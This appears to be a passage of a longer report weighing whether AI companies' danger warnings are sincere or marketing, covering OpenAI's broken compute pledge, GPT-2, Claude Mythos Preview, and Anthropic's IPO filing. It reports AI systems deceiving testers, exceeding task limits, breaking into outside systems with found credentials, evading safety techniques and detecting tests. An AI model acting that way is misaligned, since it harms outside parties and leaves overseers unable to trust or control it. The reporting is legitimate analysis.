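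OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. According to Amodei's notes, he put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands during the negotiations over Microsoft's investment, and Altman agreed. Just before the deal closed, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he said. By his account, Altman denied that the provision was there until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this.

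Sutskever collected about seventy pages of internal messages for OpenAI's board before it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He concluded that Altman's conduct did not help to create "a safe AGI". The New Yorker's reporters found that Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes contained a long series of alleged deceptions, each of which might look trivial alone, but no single damning item. Both men had turned against Altman, and Amodei now runs a competitor, but they were never close friends and reached similar conclusions separately.

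A promise OpenAI made in 2023 is a better test because it can be measured. The company announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, warned that failure could lead to "human extinction", and pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got 1% to 2%, and one of its researchers said most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

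If the four are right, OpenAI gained the credibility of a large commitment but delivered a tenth of it or less. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied that the company still has a large alignment team with plenty of computing power, doing much the same work as the old one. That is a fair answer to the claim that OpenAI gave up on safety, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

At the trial in spring 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers thought a new model could skip its internal safety board. Her account of safety giving way to competition has the advantage of being given under oath, though she too now runs a rival company. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. It was never asked whether they believed their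 own warnings.

### Altman's warnings over eleven years

Altman has left the longest record, and his private statements can be compared with his public ones. The last column lists what he or OpenAI most needed at the time, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Date | Audience | What he said | What he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Public | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Nothing obvious |
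| May 2015 | Musk, in private | Nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first | A backer |
| Summer 2017 | Intelligence officials, in private | China has its own Manhattan Project for AGI | Government money |
| May 2023 | Public | Stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult | Lawmakers' trust |
| June 2025 | Public | "We'll all get better stuff" | Customers and capital |
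| Early 2026 | The New Yorker | His "vibes" don't match much traditional AI safety | Customers and capital |
| September 2026 | Public | The industry needs to pace the frontier | Trust, after his company's agents had attacked outsiders |

In 2015 Altman said much the same in private as in public, which counts heavily against the charge that he was lying. He also kept his belief that nobody could stop AI. He told Musk so in one line in 2015. In 2023, a few days after he asked the Senate for regulation, *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* compared Altman's 2015 posts with OpenAI's 2023 principles and concluded that he "says what he believes".

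That reading was reasonable in 2023, but it fits later events less well. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started. By the logic of his 2015 posts, this should have been the most frightening moment, yet the essay is cheerful. He accepted that alignment was unsolved, but compared the problem to apps that tempt people to keep scrolling. When the New Yorker's reporters asked to meet OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." Some executives also softened their forecasts of job losses in 2026.

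Mowshowitz thinks that Altman played up the risks when it was useful and plays them down now that it isn't. The table fits that pattern fairly well, but Mowshowitz also suspects that Altman stayed candid for longer than was good for business, unless he did so to keep his staff. Altman may also have changed his mind. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used his products without catastrophe, and someone who had expected worse could sincerely have become less worried. Emails to colleagues from the months when his tone changed would help settle this, but the archive ends in 2022.

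Within hours of Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, he endorsed it in a post, although the pattern also predicts that he would have stayed cheerful while OpenAI still needed customers and capital. The post came after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, so either fear or worry about his company's reputation could explain it.

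## Warnings that came with product releases

A warning about a particular model can already be checked against what happened afterwards, unlike a warning that AI will end the world. Three well-known cases are OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

These cases became famous because a company held something back, so we can't tell from them how often launches come with warnings or whether a warning raises sales. Somebody would have to compare many launches with and without warnings to find out. The dangers in these cases were fake news, hacking, and a model that deceives people. These are much smaller than extinction, and a company that was right about one of them could still be wrong about extinction.

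### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, the model could often continue it for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. The company therefore released only a small version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size, and withheld the full model, training data and training code.

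OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was more modest than people remember. The company called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It also described the model's mistakes, such as writing about fires that burn under water. The announcement never used the phrase "too dangerous to release", which spread through press coverage, including a Wired article mentioned in *Episode #32* of the podcast Practical AI.

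Many researchers were annoyed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the next day that most academics who worked on language thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, disagreed that it was nothing special, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release it. He estimated that training a copy would cost up to about $100,000, so secrecy would give everyone a couple of months to prepare. Secrecy would keep the model from small organisations, but not from a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up.

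OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, said the gaps between releases allowed time to study the risks and benefits. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

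| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full model was barely more convincing than the previous one, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing it. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI was assessing its own release, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

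When a company holds a model back and no serious harm follows, either the danger was exaggerated or the precaution worked. The precaution can't explain much of the lack of serious harm from GPT-2, because other groups had copies within months and anyone could download the full model from November 2019.

Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, reviewed the announcement he had helped to write and found that every misuse OpenAI listed had since happened, mostly with far better models released much later. The list left out probably the most disruptive use, which was flooding the internet with low-grade text to make money. Clark admitted that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify each claim. He also suspected that holding the model back had led more people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. He recalled that some people at the time saw the release as "weird marketing for a trinket".

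GPT-2 has been the standard example of AI hype ever since, and it does show that developers can warn years too early. It is a weaker example of a sales pitch, because OpenAI had no product to sell, though it did want staff and money. The announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and a month later OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. The attention probably helped it hire and raise money, but OpenAI had also annoyed some of the researchers it might have hired.

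### Claude Mythos Preview

Three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic made a much bolder claim about a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to have such abilities before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

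Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. Once the free use ended, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced.

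Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview also advertised it. In the same announcement, the company wrote that the model had scored higher than any other on a variety of coding tests, and that its cybersecurity abilities came from its skill at coding and reasoning, which customers pay for. Anthropic also used the model's abilities to argue that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

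The Mythos announcement drew enormous publicity. In a column headed "We've been warned", Axios called the model "that powerful — and that dangerous" and noted that no regulator had forced Anthropic to restrict it. The column also reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Most of that growth came before the announcement, so Mythos can't have caused it.

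Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that officials in several countries had met with banks to assess the risk, and that by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. According to the article, this response made the threat seem greater and raised Anthropic's stature. The timing was useful for the company, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and other parts of the government were now clamouring for its model.

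### "Clearly incredible marketing"

The best-known accusation of fear-based marketing came from a competitor of Anthropic, Sam Altman, who told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the Mythos announcement was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." He also suggested that some people use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands.

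Altman was wrong about who was paying, since Anthropic was giving away credits worth $100 million. But free credits cost a company only the computing needed to provide them, and they can turn users into paying customers. Altman was also an odd person to make the complaint, given his own statements about extinction, which Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* set beside his criticism of Anthropic.

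Less than five months after the interview, his company did something similar when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI may have noticed how well Anthropic's publicity worked, or it may have found the same danger in its own model, and both could easily be true.

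The Montreal AI Ethics Institute linked the Mythos announcement to a sales tactic called FUD, or "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, coined the term in the 1970s to complain that IBM's salespeople made customers afraid of buying from a competitor. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was making people afraid of its own product. It works better if the fear is of being left out, because a bank that hears about Mythos may worry less about the model than about being the only bank without it.

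Security specialists mostly accepted that the model was good but doubted it changed as much as governments thought. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told reporters it was "a real technical advance" but that the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effect on real attacks. Someone with early access said AI had been finding more flaws than people could deal with "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and repairing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said criminals were already completing ransomware attacks in under an hour, and that most threats still didn't rely on AI.

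Others with no model to sell took the warning more seriously. The software developer Simon Willison wrote *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The podcaster Rob Wiblin made an alarmed video about the model within days. When critics said he had overdone it, he replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

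### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

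According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. It later found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of even the faster trend.

The most careful outside review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, because an attacker needs both and a model may be much better at one. To measure exploitation, it combines about 15 tests into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (likely range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some sceptics had found the two models about equally good using results from an early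 version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May 262% more. A leap in ability could explain the rise, but so could Anthropic's recent offer of up to $100 million of free searching, since older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's leader saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

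Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that if attackers gained wide access to them, everyone would have to fix software much faster. The evidence for Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws is stronger than the evidence for its claim about finding them, although the thousands of flaws the model had found made a more memorable headline.

### Counting the repairs

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) both used the figures for 2 November:

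| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Marked as withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The security company VulnCheck was unimpressed, noting that Anthropic had listed nearly 12,000 more possible flaws since September but only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck could trace 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought the criticism to a wider audience in the security industry.

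KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), published on a German site, checks VulnCheck's reading against Anthropic's figures and argues that only part of it holds up. The count covers flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It leaves out any that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products with the model and quietly fix. Nobody outside those companies knows how many such fixes there are, and they may be the programme's main benefit.

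Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to check what the company's models found. VulnCheck replied that the new service shifts this checking to the software's maintainers, and that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

The 217 recorded fixes are a poor result for a programme meant to repair software, but they aren't evidence that the warning was false. If models can find flaws much faster than people can repair them, attackers with similar models will have many to exploit. It is more reassuring that only two flaws are known to have been used in attacks. That number could be low because the warning was exaggerated or because restricting access to the model worked. These explanations are harder to separate than they were for GPT-2, which anyone could eventually download,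 because Mythos Preview was never released that way.

### Two months later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Nolan's report on the launch, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), included a picture caption noting that Anthropic had at first thought Mythos too dangerous to release. Fable 5 came with added safeguards. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer questions about cybersecurity and certain other sensitive subjects. Anthropic's Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

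Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its release roughly followed the plan Anthropic had described in April, which was to eventually offer such models widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. That weakens the cynical view that Anthropic was marketing a luxury product by announcing that hardly anyone could have it, then selling it at a premium two months later.

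Waiting longer might not have achieved much. In late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that similar abilities were already reaching models that anyone can download. So the restriction gave defenders a head start of some months, about what Anthropic had promised.

Anthropic's losses from the limited release are hard to estimate. It gave up two months of selling its strongest model to the public and supplied the computing for the free credits. But Insurance Journal reported that the amount of computing Mythos needed already limited who could use it, so Anthropic may have turned away fewer customers than it appeared to. In return, it got some of the world's largest technology companies to try the model and drew the attention of several governments. Those benefits might have made the limited release worthwhile even for a company that didn't believe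 its own warning.

Anthropic's warning about the model's hacking ability was largely accurate, but that doesn't show why the company gave it. The warning worked as publicity partly because testers could confirm that the model did much of what Anthropic said. Whatever the motive, the warning's accuracy is a reason to take the company's next warning about hacking more seriously.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport asked AI developers to behave like normal consumer companies by explaining the benefits of their products and justifying the costs. This is good advice for a company that has made up a danger. But if a normal company discovered that its product could break into other people's computers, the public would expect it to say so.

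### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception in tests. She said it was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

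This warning is harder to explain as advertising, because deceiving people and ignoring the limits of a task are faults that put customers off. OpenAI also didn't choose when the news came out, since it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because OpenAI never released the model, but the company had little to gain from exaggerating these results.

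OpenAI gave up a promising product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, which is much of what businesses want from such a model. But OpenAI still had other new products, having launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two other models the week before.

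OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to be careful. Its agents had already attacked outsiders that year, and the company had paused some model development for two weeks in the summer, as Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported. Another incident would have brought lawsuits and angry customers, and Altman had endorsed a slower pace for the industry only 16 days earlier. A company that cared only about its reputation might well have shelved the model too.

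Still, a company racing its competitors gave up the release of its newest model because of how the model behaved in tests. None of its earlier statements about extinction had required as large a sacrifice, though this one turned out to be fairly small. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

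## What companies tell investors, and which companies stay silent

Investors can sue a company for misleading them about the dangers of AI, which customers and journalists can rarely do. When a company first sells shares to the public, American law requires it to describe what could go wrong. Anthropic published such a description in October 2026, a month after one of its researchers put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

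### Why lawyers list everything

The description is part of an S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its initial public offering (IPO). Most of an S-1 covers the business and its finances. Under "risk factors", the company must explain what could make its shares a bad investment, such as new competitors or lawsuits.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the S-1 contains an important false statement or leaves out an important fact. They can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead them. But nobody wins damages because a company listed a danger that never happened, so a lawyer who is unsure whether to mention a danger usually includes it.

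The same law makes it risky to reassure investors. A company that told them its models were safe would have to defend that claim in court after the first serious accident. It can also face legal action for presenting a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. Shareholders sued Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so, and an appeals court let the case go ahead.

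Shortly before Anthropic's filing became public, the website The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and had set the company apart from its rivals. Now its officers and directors would have to sign a document that discussed it. Signing makes a false reassurance legally risky but adds little risk to a warning. Once Evan Hubinger had written that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", leaving the subject out would have been legally riskier than including it. A company that privately thought the idea was nonsense might well have included it too, so the wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The warning is also a poor sales pitch, since it sits among dozens of pages about leases, lawsuits and debt.

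### What Anthropic wrote

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's main sentence about extinction. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and by researchers, regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The concern applies to systems built or run without appropriate safeguards, particularly those that people misuse, turn into weapons or allow to act with a high degree of autonomy.

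This is milder than what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. The sentence includes no probability or date, and readers can't tell from it whether Amodei, the chief executive, is among those concerned. He had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

Anthropic was much blunter about more immediate dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing what they are doing, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". If AI did cause a catastrophe, the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover it.

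Anthropic also reported that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that people had got around its safeguards, which it called "incomplete". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlighted the disclosure that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

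If Anthropic were describing the danger to advertise its product, it would present the danger as proof of the model's power. A break-in does show skill, but a business customer reading about it will also wonder what the model might do on the customer's network. The law adequately explains the difference in tone, since Anthropic could safely attribute concerns about extinction to other people but had to admit to incidents.

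The length of the warnings attracted as much attention as the wording. Mills counted words, and Reuters counted pages in a draft it had seen in September, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’*.

| Company | Words on risk | Pages on risk, out of the main body |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 | About 80 of 261 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 | – |
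| SpaceX | – | About 38 of 277 |
| Meta | 15,600 | – |

The length of a risk section is a crude measure. Quantinuum's is nearly three-quarters as long as Anthropic's, though it makes quantum computers, which are not generally considered a threat to humanity. Meta's figure comes from 2012, when the company was still called Facebook and had far less to explain. Anthropic's section is long partly because it covers many ordinary business risks, including hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

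SpaceX is a more useful comparison, because it owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, risk factors took up about 14% of the main body of its prospectus, compared with 31% of Anthropic's draft. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a filing of this kind. If that is right, SpaceX sold its shares without giving investors a comparable warning, although Musk had been giving such warnings for years. Companies' lawyers evidently don't include extinction automatically, so Anthropic's sentence is slightly stronger evidence of its beliefs than the law alone would suggest. But SpaceX mainly sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its lawyers had less reason to dwell on AI.

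OpenAI would be the closest comparison. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's S-1 would be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares. But by late October, Anthropic's was the only technology share sale left on the autumn calendar, according to KSL's *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026).

### The danger and the remedy in one document

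Anthropic began its prospectus with AI's benefits. It wrote that for the first time in history "intelligence is something humans can build", and that AI would change the economy more than industrialisation or electricity had. AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well". Anthropic promised to work with free societies against the use of AI for mass surveillance. It also said that building safe systems was a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

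This is the "better us than them" argument, addressed to investors. If AI is both the most valuable and the most dangerous technology in history, a company that can manage it deserves a very high valuation. The explanation that developers warn to gain status, staff and capital predicted this argument better than the other explanations did, because it implies that developers will present danger and promise together. But an executive who sincerely believed the argument would also present them together.

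Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and did not disclose how much it spent. Earlier in September, it had reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the filing in detail and says it makes the danger of AI sound smaller than Anthropic believes it to be. Mowshowitz notes that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. He argues that the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and he thinks it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic gave investors a calmer account of its intentions than it gives recruits and the public.

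Amodei's September essay gave recursive self-improvement as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making it the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The two statements are compatible if every company slows down together, as Amodei proposed, and Anthropic told investors that letting in outside evaluators is the only step it would take alone to pace itself. But investors have now paid for a plan that depends on what Amodei wants to slow. Mills also notes that some of the computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, so a slowdown would leave Anthropic paying for machines it wasn't fully using.

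In its IPO filing, Anthropic listed its own safety views as a business risk because they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). In a recent example, President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that, whoever won, the fight could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases.

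The blacklisting hurt Anthropic, which counts against the view that safety talk only ever helps a company. But it happened because Anthropic refused a customer, which is riskier than warning about extinction. Altman has warned about extinction too, and the government didn't blacklist OpenAI.

### The limits of Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic also told investors that it can't fully check how safe its models are. Models may detect that they are being tested, which the company called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", The Straits Times reported. AI researchers have warned that models change their behaviour when they detect a test. Models also sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and Anthropic may not discover these abilities until after release, when they have already caused serious incidents.

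Mills pointed to Anthropic's related admission that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

Anthropic's disclosure that its tests are unreliable suggests that it isn't trying to hide its problems, although its lawyers had good reason to insist on the disclosure. But if the tests are unreliable, Anthropic could understate the danger without knowing it, and investors couldn't tell from the prospectus. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to let in would be better able to check.

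### Did the warning put investors off?

Anthropic sold its shares in a bad month for AI companies. In early November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*, major investors were questioning a $1.5 trillion valuation, and a smaller or later sale looked possible. The investors were worried about a sell-off in AI shares rather than the risk of AI causing human extinction.

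On 18 November Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, up 17%, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

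Direct Message News (2026) wrote that investors had read about existential risk and bought $81 billion of shares "anyway". A critic could equally say that they bought because of the warnings, and the sale doesn't show which is right. Investors had been hearing Amodei's warnings for years, and the S-1 had been public for more than three weeks when the price was set, so the first-day rise in the share price was not a reaction to the filing. Such rises are common because banks tend to price new shares a little low.

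Investors in the sale made the largest purchase of new shares in history despite a written warning about the end of humanity. That weakens the defenders' claim that such warnings are bad for business, at least with investors, but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

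To measure the effect of a warning, economists would normally use an event study. They compare what a share did just after the news with what it would probably have done otherwise:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the movement of the whole market

If a share rises 3% on a day when the market's movement implied a 1% rise, its abnormal return is 2%. Averaging abnormal returns over many warnings would show whether investors like or dislike the warnings. No published study appears to have done this for extinction warnings.

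Measuring how warnings affect a company's value would have been hard. Anthropic had no daily share price until 19 November 2026, and private valuations change only when a company raises money. Google has a share price, but an interview with Demis Hassabis is a tiny part of any week's news about the company. Many warnings also arrive with a new model, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview, so a rise in value might be due to the model rather than the warning.

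### Softer forecasts about jobs

If executives adjust their warnings to suit investors, the change should be easiest to see in the months before a share sale. In May 2026, with both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around $1 trillion, Altman and Amodei became more optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026) explicitly connected their change in tone to the share sales in its headline.

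Altman told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted" that it hadn't. He had also tried letting AI answer his messages but went back to answering them himself, because people care about dealing with each other. He defended his earlier warning, saying that he had seen a real risk and thought people should talk about it, and that the warning might still come true.

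Amodei argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them perhaps ten times as productive. Rogelberg remembers Amodei's earlier forecast as covering half of all white-collar jobs, when it covered only half of entry-level ones, so Amodei's retreat looks larger than it was. Altman's retreat was also smaller than it sounded. In the June 2025 interview that Rogelberg quotes, Altman predicted that many jobs would disappear, but he also said people had always been good at finding new things to do.

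The data support Altman's account of why he changed his mind reasonably well. The Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's launch, or in how long people in the jobs most exposed to AI stayed unemployed. But technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by May, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025, and several cited AI. A company about to sell shares would welcome an optimistic reading of this mixed evidence, but an honest forecaster whose prediction hadn't come true might welcome it too.

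OpenAI and Anthropic also differed in their public statements. In the same week as Altman's interview, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* treated the two appearances as evidence of a split between the companies. Days after Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for the share sale, it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if other developers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

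The share sale may explain why Altman sounded more cheerful, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour well. A company trying to calm its investors would be unlikely to call for a slowdown in its own business. Job forecasts don't follow share sales across the industry, either. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, predicted that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months, although Microsoft had been public for four decades.

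### The companies that don't warn

If fear helped sell AI, many more companies should be warning about its dangers. *Unmitigated?* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the widest survey of what large companies say about the dangers of AI. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

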